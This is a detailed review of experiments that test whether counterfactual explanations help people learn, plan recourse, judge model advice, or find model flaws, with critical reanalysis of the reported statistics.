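Another, simpler possibility is that a close counterfactual locates a threshold more exactly. Suppose a bank approves anyone with an income of at least 50, in thousands, and rejects an applicant who earns 40. If a trainee sees (40) → (50) and knows that this is the smallest change that works, she can infer that the threshold is 50. Even if she doesn't know that, she can infer that it is above 40 and no higher than 50. A plausible counterfactual copied from a past applicant might be (40) → (65). The threshold could then be anywhere above 40 and up to 65, so she can't tell whether someone who earns 55 would get the loan.

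The restriction to training data can also add irrelevant changes. In an invented example, a diet contains (3, 2, 0, 4, 3) leaves of the five plants. The closest counterfactual might be (3, 2, 0, 4, 4), where one more leaf of plant 5 satisfies the rule. If that diet is missing from the training data, the program might return (4, 2, 0, 4, 5) instead. The player then sees changes to plants 1 and 5 and can't tell which mattered.

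Plausibility had little chance to help in this experiment. The researchers generated every possible diet equally often, then trained the model on a small sample so that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. A diet missing from the sample was therefore just as realistic as one in it. In real lending data, where age, income and savings tend to rise together, requiring plausibility could spare a trainee from studying combinations she will never meet.

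Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusions to novices exploring unfamiliar data, and call for larger studies to confirm them. Every feature in the game is a leaf count, players can make any change they like, and changing one plant never affects another. An experienced loan officer would have expectations about real applicants, and might find a close but odd counterfactual distracting. The experiment gives good reason not to assume that plausible counterfactuals teach better, but one abstract task can't show that the closest ones teach better in general.

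### Better and worse outcomes

A counterfactual can also show how things could have gone worse. A bank could tell a successful applicant that she would have been refused with an income of 45,000. In *For Better or Worse*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2023) tested whether the direction matters, using the easier version of the rule. They recruited 161 people and analysed data from 158, split into four groups. After every two rounds, depending on their group, players saw two diets that would have done better, two that would have done worse, one of each, or no counterfactuals.

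Counterfactuals with better outcomes worked best. From round 4 onward, players who saw them were significantly ahead of those who saw no counterfactuals. From round 7 they were also significantly ahead of players who saw only worse outcomes, and from round 8 they were significantly ahead of the mixed group. The mixed group beat the group with no counterfactuals in the last five rounds. Players who saw only worse outcomes did not differ significantly from those who saw no counterfactuals.

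| Feedback | Plants classified correctly, out of 10 | Rating of the feedback, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Better outcomes | 6.62 | 0.756 |
| One of each | 6.00 | 0.754 |
| Worse outcomes | 5.24 | 0.705 |
| No counterfactuals | 6.70 | 0.760 |

In the questions about plants, the only significant difference was between better and worse outcomes ($p=0.028$). The high score without counterfactuals is probably misleading because the researchers dropped anyone who answered "I do not know". A relatively large share of that group did so, leaving the players who were surest of their answers. The ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

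Kuhl and colleagues explain the result by "regulatory fit", the idea that feedback works better when it matches what a person is trying to do. Players wanted the pack to grow, and explanations that described better outcomes showed them how. In AIhub's *Counterfactuals in explainable AI* (2023), an interview about the study, Kuhl suggests that this fit may have increased players' satisfaction and motivation. The ratings do not support the suggestion about satisfaction, and the study did not measure motivation. Kuhl also says that one surprise was that the ratings did not differ, even from those of players who got no explanations.

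We would also expect this result if many players were copying the good diets in the feedback. A worse outcome can reveal as much about the rule as a better one. If a player feeds her pack two leaves of plant 4 and learns that three would have been worse, she has found the upper end of the useful range. But she has to work that out herself, and the feedback gives her no better diet to copy. The mixed group had half as many good diets to copy as the group with better outcomes, and its results fell in between.

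Players may have done more than copy, since those who saw better outcomes also classified the plants more accurately than those who saw worse ones. However, players whose packs are growing see more successful diets and could learn from those. Researchers would need to add a few final rounds with no feedback and a new starting diet to find out.

### A newer version with a help button

*The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust* (Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) adapted the game to compare two programs that search for counterfactuals within limits set by the user. DiCE looks for a varied set of close counterfactuals, while UFCE looks for the nearest one that changes up to three features. On each of three planets, players had to find a healthy diet for one alien within a budget for collecting leaves. After a failed attempt, players in the two counterfactual groups could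 press a help button for suggestions. The control group had no such button.

The study had 101 participants, mostly young people from an online education company, and the researchers analysed data from 70 of them. Both counterfactual groups scored significantly higher than the control group, and UFCE's users scored higher than DiCE's ($p=0.022$). Both groups were also better than the control group at saying which plants mattered, with no difference between the two.

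The quality of the suggestions therefore explains the difference between the programs better than how much people learned. Users had help during the scored task, so a program that suggests better diets raises their scores directly. UFCE's users also reported relying on the suggestions more, and they rated the suggestions as more useful for learning to choose a good diet. They did no better than DiCE's users on the question about plants, which they had to answer without help. But the two groups had only 20 and 26 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in learning.

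Trust in the system as a whole was almost the same in all three groups. Players who received no explanations trusted its predictions about as much as those who had just received useful advice from it.

### Predicting who is over the alcohol limit

*Features of Explainability*, by Warren, Keane and Byrne, includes the unaided test that the games lack. Participants learned to predict the answers of an imaginary app that determines whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applies a standard formula to five features: the amount drunk, the length of the drinking session, body weight, gender, and whether the person's stomach is full.

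Each participant first judged 40 people and, after each answer, saw the app's verdict. One group also saw a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another saw a causal explanation, "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units." The control group saw only a description, "John is over the limit." All three groups then judged 40 new people with no feedback or explanations.

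| | Counterfactual | Causal | Description only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both halves combined | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, out of 40 | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust, out of 40 | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The percentages are averages over all 80 questions, not scores on the unaided test. Participants scored 4.6 points higher (plus or minus about 3.4) with counterfactuals than with descriptions, or roughly two more correct answers in every 40. This difference was significant ($p=0.003$), but causal explanations did not differ significantly from either of the others. Half of the people in the questions were over the limit, so giving the same answer every time would have scored 50%. Even with counterfactuals, participants were far from mastering the app.

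The lead was not significantly larger in the unaided half than in the first half. Warren, Keane and Byrne take this to mean that counterfactuals helped in both halves but that no learning transferred from one to the other. But participants answered each question in the first half before seeing its explanation, so if the explanations caused the early lead, they must have taught people something useful for later cases. The alternative is that the counterfactual group happened to be slightly better from the start, which a test before the explanations would have revealed.

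Whichever explanation they saw, participants improved from the first half to the second on questions about gender and stomach fullness, but not on those about drinks, weight or time. A counterfactual ought to help with the numerical features, because it shows a value on the other side of the threshold. But in this task the number of drinks that puts someone over the limit depends on weight, gender and time, so what a participant learns about John may be wrong for a lighter person. In the 2022 Alien Zoo experiment, by contrast, four leaves of plant 5 were enough to make plant 2 count, whatever else was in the diet.

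The explanation types ranked differently on ratings than on accuracy. Participants were significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with causal explanations, and trusted the app more, although the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. Counterfactuals improved accuracy compared with plain descriptions, which gave no explanation, but did not significantly change satisfaction or trust. Causal explanations had lower average ratings than plain descriptions but slightly higher average accuracy.

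Other experiments have found similar gaps, or no benefit. *Features of Explainability* describes a study by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) with a simulated app for choosing insulin doses. People who saw rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative reported understanding the app better than people who saw no explanations, but they were no better at predicting its advice. *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* describes an experiment by Dai and colleagues (2022) in which people performed about as well with counterfactuals as with plain descriptions, in both a farming task and an abstract one, and rated the two as similarly helpful.

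*Let's go to the Alien Zoo* suggests that counterfactuals had a larger effect in the game because players acted on the feedback, while people in some earlier studies only read examples. Educational research supports active learning. But players could also copy the counterfactuals, which someone judging new drivers can't do, so part of the larger effect may come from copying rather than learning.

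### One counterfactual for several similar cases

All these experiments gave each case its own counterfactual. Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, tried using one counterfactual for several similar cases. The idea came from dairy farmers who were testing a program that predicts which cows will fall ill. A farmer might see five cows with similar blood-cell counts and the same predicted disease. Five different target values would be hard to remember, but a single value that applies to all five might reveal a pattern.

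The program starts with five similar cases and generates an ordinary counterfactual for each. It finds the two features that change most often, then takes pairs of values for those features from real cases with the other outcome. It tries each pair on all five cases and keeps the pair that changes the model's answer in the most cases.

The researchers tested this with 207 people and a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. One group saw individual counterfactuals. For example, Tom might have needed to work 50 hours a week and Mary 62. A second group saw shared counterfactuals, such as 50 hours for both Tom and Mary. A third saw the shared counterfactuals plus a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. Participants studied 40 people and then judged 40 new ones without help.

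The individual and shared counterfactuals did not differ significantly in proximity, and all of them changed exactly two features. The two sets would therefore have scored nearly the same on most intrinsic evaluations, so comparing them is a useful test of whether people can learn different things from sets with similar scores.

| | Accuracy on the unaided test | Improvement from the first half | Satisfaction, out of 40 |
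|---|---|---|---|
| Individual counterfactuals | 81.6% | 1.9 points | 26.6 |
| Shared counterfactuals | 83.9% | 4.9 points | 25.8 |
| Shared counterfactuals and hint | 83.2% | 3.4 points | 28.5 |

The paper reports "modest but definite improvements" from shared counterfactuals, but its evidence is weaker than that. The three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in improvement from the first half to the second. The claim relies on a test for a trend across the groups ($p=0.013$). That test treats the 40 questions as the sample instead of the 207 people, so it is weak evidence of whether other people would show the same pattern. It also assumes that the hint helps, but the group with the hint scored slightly lower than the group without it.

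Participants were already right about 80% of the time in the first half, which left little room to improve. Most adults have some idea of who earns a high salary, the kind of prior knowledge the Alien Zoo was designed to exclude. Accuracy rose by about 3 points overall between the two halves, but because every group saw counterfactuals of some kind, the whole rise could have come from practice and seeing the correct answers.

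The order of the cases may matter as well. The program showed the 40 training cases in random order, so some related cases appeared closer together than others. Participants tended to do better on sets whose cases appeared close together, especially if they had the hint (a correlation of −0.69 between distance and accuracy). Warren and colleagues recommend showing related cases one after another. This would be easy for a teacher to try, but the correlation comes from only eight sets of cases and could be due to chance.

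## Experiments in which people act on or check a model's decisions

A student who learns to identify birds from counterfactual explanations eventually has to do so without them. But a refused loan applicant can consult the bank's explanation while planning what to do, and a therapist can read an explanation before accepting or rejecting a model's advice. For the loan applicant and the therapist, researchers need to measure how good people's plans and decisions are while they have the explanation.

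### Planning a second application

Recourse means changing one's situation to reverse an unfavourable automated decision. Computer scientists who study recourse have mostly assumed that counterfactuals are the best explanations for this purpose. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested this assumption in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* by comparing counterfactuals with reason codes, which are ranked lists of the features that counted most in a decision. Many lenders already use some version of reason codes in credit scoring.

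Participants played career counsellors helping students whose internship applications had failed. Each student's résumé listed four skills, rated from zero to five stars. Participants also saw feedback from a supposed hiring manager. The feedback was either a counterfactual (a set of ratings that would have got the student hired) or a ranking of the three most important skills. Participants then chose up to four courses from a timetable covering three semesters. Each course added one star, but most subjects were available only in some semesters. The plan had to get the student accepted quickly because the student was struggling to pay rent. A successful plan earned the participant 5 cents if it took two semesters and 1 cent if it took three.

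The model accepted or rejected students by adding up their stars with fixed weights, and its inputs did not include the timetable or the rent. In half of the tasks, the courses in the counterfactual fitted into two semesters. In the other half, they took three, although another successful plan took only two. In the main experiment, 100 people worked with both kinds of feedback.

| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
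|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Semesters needed, timetable fits the counterfactual | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Semesters needed, timetable conflicts with it | 2.90 | 2.47 |

The difference in acceptance was not significant ($p=0.57$), but both differences in time were. Every successful plan took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about nine in ten took three, compared with just under half of those made with reason codes.

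Most participants who saw a counterfactual followed it closely. Those who saw reason codes mentioned time more often, and many turned to the second-ranked skill when courses in the top one came too late. For example, a counterfactual might call for three more stars in statistics when the third statistics course runs only in the summer. A counsellor who has only this plan can't tell whether extra algebra would work instead, but knowing that algebra ranks second would give her a reason to try it.

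The average times include only accepted plans, so failed plans, however quick, do not affect them. The comparison for conflicting timetables leaves out 18 of the 100 participants because they had no accepted plan with one or both formats. This probably matters little, since acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the formats for either kind of timetable.

Counterfactuals saved 0.08 semesters when the timetable fitted and cost 0.43 when it did not. If $q$ is the share of applicants whose circumstances conflict with the advice, and the same differences hold elsewhere, counterfactuals save time on average only if

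$$0.08\,(1-q) > 0.43\,q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q < 0.16$$

Nobody knows what $q$ is for real applicants. Upadhyay and colleagues expect conflicts to be common, and give the example of a parent who can't take on more shifts because of childcare. They designed the conflicting timetables to make the counterfactual a poor plan, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

### Good scores and slower plans

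These counterfactuals would have scored very well on the usual intrinsic measures. The researchers generated all 1,296 possible résumés and, for each rejected student, searched for the nearest one that the model accepted. Each counterfactual was therefore valid, as close as possible to the original and identical to a case in the data.

The formulas for validity, proximity and plausibility don't include the timetable, so a counterfactual scores the same whether or not it fits the timetable. When the timetable changed, the average time rose from 2.00 to 2.90 semesters but all three scores stayed the same, so a developer who checked only the scores would have missed the increase.

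A search program could account for the timetable if someone entered it. Letting applicants set limits before the search should help with obstacles they can list in advance, but Upadhyay and colleagues doubt that any program could include everything that matters to an applicant. An applicant who understands which features matter can adapt when an unexpected obstacle appears.

### Two suggestions instead of one

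In another of their experiments, Upadhyay and colleagues showed 102 people either two counterfactuals side by side or reason codes.

| | Two counterfactuals | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Semesters needed, both suggestions fit | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| Semesters needed, only one fits | 2.13 | 2.34 |
| Semesters needed, neither fits | 2.95 | 2.36 |

The second suggestion clearly helped more students get accepted. It also gave participants a faster plan to choose when only one of the two suggestions fitted. When neither fitted, most participants still followed one, and some wrote that they had no choice. A company may be reluctant to give applicants many counterfactuals, because they could use them to work out its decision rule or find superficial changes that get them accepted.

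More detail did not always help. A further experiment with 100 people compared reason codes with a bar chart that also showed how much each skill counted. Acceptance was about the same, but when the timetable was awkward, plans took slightly longer with the chart (2.62 semesters, against 2.52 with reason codes, $p=0.01$). Some participants apparently saw one very long bar and put too much effort into that skill.

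In each of the three experiments, between 74% and 76% of participants preferred the alternative to reason codes, whether that was one counterfactual, two counterfactuals or the bar chart. People who liked counterfactuals praised their exact numbers. A company that chose a format by asking applicants would therefore have chosen one that led to slower plans whenever the timetable interfered.

### Ranges instead of single values

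A counterfactual usually gives one value for each feature, and an applicant may not be able to match it exactly. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues compared single values with ranges. For example, one version suggested an income of $854, and the other suggested an income from $412 to $1,013. The program that produced the ranges guarantees that the model will approve any application whose features all fall inside them.

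The study had 252 participants, who imagined that a lender had refused them a loan. Each saw an explanation that gave either single values or ranges, presented as a table, as sentences or as marks on number lines. They answered 12 questions about the model with the explanation in view. Some questions asked which change would most likely lead to approval, and others asked whether the model would approve a new application. The rest asked which feature of an approved application could change the least before the model would refuse it.

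People who saw ranges answered 9.24 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.46 for those who saw single values. The three presentations did not differ significantly in how well people understood the model, but participants were faster with number lines (about 6.0 minutes) than with sentences (about 8.2 minutes).

Ranges have a large advantage partly because they contain more of the answers. Someone who sees a range from $412 to $1,013 knows that $950 is acceptable and that $1,010 is close to the edge, provided the other features are also within their ranges. They couldn't tell either from a single value of $854. Of the 125 people who saw single values, 45 described assuming that an application close to the counterfactual would be approved, which often isn't true. Applicants need the extra information in ranges, so the advantage is real, but it does not show that ranges are easier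 to understand than single values containing the same information.

People who saw ranges were also more satisfied and felt they understood the model better. Across the whole study, people who were more confident in their understanding tended to score higher. This supports the use of ratings more than the internship results do, but ranges raised both confidence and scores, which would produce some correlation even if people were poor judges of their own understanding.

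Nobody in this study had to plan around an obstacle. A student who knew the acceptable range for each skill might have found a quicker set of courses, but researchers would need to repeat the internship task with ranges to test this.

### Judging a model's advice

Loan officers and clinicians may see a model's recommendation before making their own decision. They need to follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. A counterfactual might help by showing what the recommendation depends on. If changing a trivial detail in a loan application would change the recommendation, the loan officer has a reason to doubt it.

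Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, studied how explanations affect decisions in predictive process monitoring, which uses records of a business process to predict how current cases will end. A group of 179 students, researchers and online workers judged four loan applications. For each application, they made one decision after seeing the model's prediction and another after seeing an explanation, which was a counterfactual, an if-then rule or a chart of the most important features. The model was wrong about two of the four applications. The experimenters told some participants that the model was 96% accurate and others that it was 63% accurate, although everyone saw predictions from the same model.

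| Correct decisions out of 4 | Told 96%, before → after | Told 63%, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.14 → 2.21 | 2.13 → 2.45 |
| Rule | 2.27 → 2.23 | 2.39 → 2.52 |
| Counterfactual | 1.70 → 1.85 | 2.39 → 2.84 |

Only people who saw counterfactuals and believed that the model was 63% accurate improved significantly ($p=0.002$). Chae and colleagues suggest that people who doubted the model examined the explanations more critically. Participants were less satisfied with counterfactuals than with the other explanations, so higher ratings again did not go with better performance.

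However, the published averages for this group are inconsistent. After seeing the counterfactuals, its members reportedly agreed with the model on an average of 3.48 out of 4 applications. The model was right on two of the four, so someone who agreed with it every time would get two right, and someone who agreed three times could get at most three right. A person who agrees $A$ times can make at most $6-A$ correct decisions, so the group's average could not have been higher than $6-3.48=2.52$, but the paper reports 2.84. If the agreement figure is correct, counterfactuals added at most 0.13 correct decisions on average, not 0.45.

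The evidence is also limited because no group reconsidered its decisions without an explanation, so some of the improvement could have come from having a second chance. The researchers tested each group's improvement separately, but did not test whether counterfactuals helped more than the other explanations, or whether they helped doubtful users more than trusting ones.

In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023), seven experienced therapists and ten students with no clinical training watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth and rated the quality of the movement. They first gave their own rating, then saw the model's rating and could change theirs. In one condition, the system showed the three features of the movement that counted most toward the model's rating. In the other, it added counterfactuals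 showing how those features would have to change for the model to give a different rating. Each person rated eight cases in each condition, and the model was wrong about five of the eight.

With counterfactuals, participants accepted the model's wrong ratings in 39 fewer decisions, but also rejected its correct ratings in 10 more. The net gain was 29 correct decisions out of 136, or 21%. Lee and Chew's abstract incorrectly describes this 21% as a reduction in overreliance on wrong advice. The gain was much smaller for therapists (5 decisions out of 56) than for lay people (24 out of 80).

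Whether counterfactuals do more good than harm depends on how often the model is wrong. In each condition, participants made 85 decisions with wrong advice and 51 with correct advice. Counterfactuals therefore reduced acceptance of wrong advice by about 46 percentage points and acceptance of correct advice by about 20. If these rates held for a model that is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, counterfactuals would prevent about 5 errors and cause about 18. They would do more good than harm only if the model were wrong at least 30% of the time. People might react differently to a more accurate model, so a study in which most of the advice is wrong can't show how counterfactuals would affect decisions in a clinic with a good model.

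The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of counterfactuals on overreliance. When the model was wrong, seeing its advice lowered lay people's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 18.0 points with important features alone and by 14.0 points with counterfactuals. This 4-point difference is surprisingly small if counterfactuals prevented 28 mistakes in 50 decisions. The lay people were probably already doing better in the counterfactual condition before they saw any advice, perhaps because the cases were easier.

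Participants' trust in the system was 45 out of 100 with counterfactuals and 74 without them. Lee and Chew point out that the lower figure is closer to the model's actual success rate of 37.5%. The same level of trust would be too low for a model that was nearly always right. Decisions took an average of 75 seconds with counterfactuals and 57 without them, and participants found the version with counterfactuals less useful and more frustrating.

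Some professionals may not use counterfactuals at all. Upadhyay and colleagues describe a qualitative study by Yacoby and colleagues in which judges received counterfactuals with pre-trial risk assessments. The judges first misinterpreted the counterfactuals, then ignored them and relied on their own expertise.

### Finding a model's flaws

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether counterfactuals help people find out if a model relies on something it shouldn't. They generated pictures of two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. When the legs were ambiguous, a blue animal was more likely to be a Peeky and a red one a Stretchy. A network trained on these pictures learned to use the legs, the colour and, to a lesser extent, the shape of the blocks.

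Participants said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network's decisions. One group saw 50 counterfactual pictures, arranged in rows that each showed an animal gradually changing from one kind to the other. A baseline group saw 50 ordinary pictures sorted by how confidently the network classified them. A third group saw regions that the network associated with automatically discovered concepts, and did worse than guessing.

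| Correct answers | Sorted pictures | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| All five attributes | 80.8% | 84.5% |
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% |

In an analysis of 192 people across the three groups, counterfactuals and sorted pictures did not differ significantly overall ($p=0.44$). Counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, which was the hardest of the relevant attributes to spot in the sorted pictures. A developer looking for hidden biases might value that more than the overall average. However, the researchers had not planned the comparisons for single attributes, so the result needs repeating.

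Counterfactuals also led more people to think, wrongly, that the background mattered. When the program changed the animal, it also changed the background slightly, typically by 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for leg position. The background change would barely affect a proximity score, but 12 participants took it as a sign that the background was relevant.

Some developers want to find faults in agents, such as programs that play games. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) introduced a method for showing how a video game frame would have to differ for an agent to choose another move. It warns against grading these frames by the agent's probability of choosing the other move, since unrealistic frames and adversarial perturbations can also score well. Participants rated their own understanding of the agent before and after seeing the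 frames.

Olson and colleagues used a more objective task in a later paper on the method, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). They asked people with no expertise in machine learning to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. Everyone saw both agents with and without explanations. One group received generated counterfactual frames, while another received counterfactuals from a simpler nearest-neighbour method. The design can therefore show what people learn from the explanations beyond what they learn by watching the game, and whether generated frames help more than the simpler counterfactuals.

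The clue in such a task can be hard to spot. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which compares a newer method with Olson's, includes frames for a Space Invaders agent that can't see the laser cannon. In the examples for this agent, neither method moves the cannon, even when the counterfactual move is the opposite of the original one. For a normal agent, both methods sometimes move it. A user therefore has to compare several frames to notice that the cannon never moves.

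### What each outcome measures

| Study | What participants did | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Upadhyay and colleagues | Planned courses for a rejected applicant | The model accepts the new application, preferably soon |
| VanNostrand and colleagues | Answered questions with the explanation in view | They can tell which changes the model would accept |
| Chae and colleagues | Accepted or rejected loan applications | Their decisions match the true outcomes |
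| Lee and Chew | Rated patients' movements | Their ratings match an expert therapist's |
| Sixt and colleagues | Judged which attributes were relevant | They know what the model relies on |
| Olson and colleagues | Chose the flawed agent from a pair | They can recognise a faulty model |

People can do well on one of these outcomes and badly on another, partly because a counterfactual has a different role in each task. In the internship experiment, the counterfactual was the advice, and people followed it too closely. In Lee and Chew's experiment, the advice was the model's rating, and the counterfactual showed how that rating could have been different, which may have encouraged people to question it. People who rely less on a model's rating therefore won't necessarily be more critical of a suggested plan.

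In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that participants considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. If the researchers had measured only whether people rejected biased models, an explanation that helps people find biases would have looked useless.

When a model wrongly refuses an applicant, a valid counterfactual can help her get the loan next time, but a loan officer can't tell from it that the refusal was a mistake. These tasks also left the explanation in view or tested people on the model right after they had studied it, so they provide little evidence about whether people learned a subject well enough to use it later on their own.

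### Contesting a decision

A refused applicant may believe the bank should change its decision rather than expect her to change her finances. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026), Freiesleben, Meding and König ask whether a counterfactual can give her grounds to contest the refusal. The paper won a Best Paper Award at AIES 2026, a conference on AI, ethics and society, according to MCML's *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Work on Algorithmic Contestability* (2026).

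Their mathematical argument uses $p(x)$, the true probability that someone with features $x$ repays, and $\tau$, the threshold above which the bank is willing to lend. The correct decision given those features, $d(x)$, is to approve if $p(x)>\tau$ and refuse otherwise. The bank doesn't know $p(x)$, so it bases its actual decision, $\hat d(x)$, on a model's estimate. The applicant has grounds to contest the decision if $\hat d(x)\neq d(x)$.

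A counterfactual $x'$ is a similar case that gets a different decision, so $\hat d(x)\neq\hat d(x')$. The applicant might argue that two such similar people should be treated alike, so $d(x)=d(x')$. If she is right about that, then

$$\hat d(x)\neq d(x)\quad\text{or}\quad \hat d(x')\neq d(x')$$

Suppose a bank refuses someone who earns 49,900 but would have approved her at 50,000. If both cases deserve the same decision, the model must be wrong about at least one of them, but the argument doesn't show which. The bank could reply that its mistake would be to approve her at 50,000.

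Her assumption may also be false. A bank that lends only above some threshold has to treat people just below it differently from people just above it, even if its model is perfect. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical applicants aged 17 and 18, of whom only the older can legally sign a loan contract.

This proof shows that a counterfactual can't establish that a particular decision is wrong, even when the applicant's intuition about similar cases is correct. Counterfactuals may still help people find wrong decisions, because evidence of an error in a similar case can be a reason to investigate. Freiesleben and colleagues consider such evidence weak, since most models make errors somewhere, but they did not test how applicants or banks would react to it. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) cites a similar doubt about whether counterfactuals provide enough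 information to contest a decision in court.

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision maker to reverse a decision:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** A bank could have trained many models by the same procedure, with similar accuracy. If 40% of them would approve the applicant and 60% would refuse her, a model drawn at random from them has at least a 40% chance of making the wrong decision about her.
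- **Incorrect data.** The applicant can prove that she earns 52,000, not the 42,000 in the bank's records, and the model approves her when the bank enters the right figure.
- **Evidence that the model didn't consider.** A student accused of cheating can produce dated drafts that show she wrote the essay herself.

A counterfactual could still help people find incorrect data. If the bank says an income of 50,000 would have been enough, an applicant who earns 52,000 has reason to check the bank's record of her income. She would then need the bank to run the model on the correct figure, since approval at 50,000 doesn't guarantee approval at 52,000.

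The argument also applies only to decisions that are wrong by the decision maker's own standards. Someone who objects to the standards themselves may need different evidence. A counterfactual showing that race influenced the decision, as in the law-school example, could support a discrimination complaint even if the model predicted repayment correctly.

### Evidence from real decisions

None of these studies tests a deployed system. The internship applicants were imaginary, and so were the loans that participants sought in VanNostrand and colleagues' study. Lee and Chew's study came closest to real practice because it used experienced therapists and videos of real patients, but the participants rated recordings that an expert had already assessed and did not decide anyone's treatment.

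The studies therefore don't show whether real applicants who receive counterfactuals are more likely to reapply, or to succeed when they do. A lender that already sends reason codes could test this by randomly assigning some refused applicants to receive counterfactuals instead and following both groups. It would need to follow them long enough to include people who take a year to raise their income. By then, the lender may have changed its model and the original advice may no longer be valid.

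The lender should also record whether the new loans are repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues describe successful recourse as a change in both the decision and the facts behind it, so that the applicant gets the loan and repays it. If an applicant reaches the required income by taking a second job for two months, the model may approve her, but she could end up worse off than if the lender had refused her again.

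## Tests that replace people with simulated learners

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers usually test only a few explanation methods on a few dozen participants. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers often pick those methods because they are popular, with little reason to think they suit the task. A simulated learner is a trained model or a language model that stands in for a participant. It can process thousands of examples in an afternoon, and researchers can repeat a test with one detail changed, which is difficult with people because they remember the first attempt.

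Simulation also helps when the intended users, such as clinicians, are hard to recruit or when a design is still changing. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) explores whether 14 language models can rate explanations during prototyping. But these ratings, like ratings from people, don't show whether an explanation helps with a task, so other researchers simulate the task.

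### Student models that take the test without explanations

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat an explanation as something that a teacher gives to a student. The teacher is a trained model, and the student is a second model that learns to predict the teacher's outputs. One copy of the student trains on inputs and the teacher's outputs. Another copy trains on the same material plus an explanation of each output. Both copies then predict the teacher's outputs for new inputs, without any explanations. The benefit of the explanations is the difference between their scores:

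$$\text{Benefit}=A(f_{S,\hat E},f_T)-A(f_{S,\hat D},f_T),\qquad A(f_S,f_T)=\mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x)=f_T(x)\}\bigr]$$

Here $f_T$ is the teacher, $f_{S,\hat E}$ is the student trained with explanations and $f_{S,\hat D}$ is the student trained without them. $A$ is the share of new inputs on which student and teacher agree. The same procedure would work with people. Pruthi and colleagues imagine a prospective graduate student who studies past applications and their outcomes. The admissions committee's explanations have value if they help her predict later decisions. A remark that the committee received too many applications would not help her do that.

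The student must not see explanations during the test because an explanation can reveal the answer. Suppose a program highlights the first few words of every film review that the teacher classifies as positive, and the next few words of every negative one. A student who sees the highlights during the test can score 100% by checking where they are, without learning anything about how the teacher classifies reviews. Counterfactual explanations reveal the answer even more directly. If a bank tells an applicant that she would have been approved with an income of 50,000, any reader knows that the model refused her.

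Pruthi and colleagues included these positional highlights as a check. After training on 1,000 reviews without explanations, one student agreed with the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews. Agreement was 93.9% when the training reviews had highlights on the words the teacher weighted most heavily (its "attention"), and 82.8% when they had the positional highlights.

The safeguard did not work perfectly with a smaller student, which had to learn to reproduce the highlights as well as predict the outputs. After 4,000 reviews, it scored 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with random highlights, 77.4% with positional ones and 78.1% with attention. Most of its gain therefore came from having an extra training task, not from what the highlights marked. Tests like this need to compare explanations with meaningless ones as well as with none.

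These experiments also tested two intrinsic scores, which measure how the teacher's output changes after removing the highlighted words or keeping only them. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour near one input, came first on both scores but was among the least useful methods for the students. Overall, rankings by the intrinsic scores agreed only moderately with rankings by usefulness to the students (a rank correlation of 0.39).

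The choice of student also affected the ranking. Changing the training settings of one kind of student made little difference, and the resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.95. The average fell to 0.52 across different kinds of student and ways of using the explanations. Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging over several students and checking the results with the intended users where possible.

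They tried such a check with 30 crowd-workers, who each read 60 film reviews and predicted the teacher's output for 20 of them without explanations. The workers averaged 69% after seeing attention highlights, 68% after LIME and 75% after random highlights. None of the differences was significant, and with about ten people per group the study could have detected only a very large difference. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes the ranking from the student models.

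### Counterfactuals as training data

Those experiments used highlighted words as explanations. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives student models counterfactuals instead. In an experiment with artificial data in two interlocking crescents, one student trained on 20 ordinary points and another on ten points and their ten counterfactuals. The second student's answers matched the teacher's more closely. Both students had 20 examples, so the advantage did not come from having more data. A point and its nearest counterfactual lie on opposite sides of the teacher's decision boundary, which shows the student where the boundary runs.

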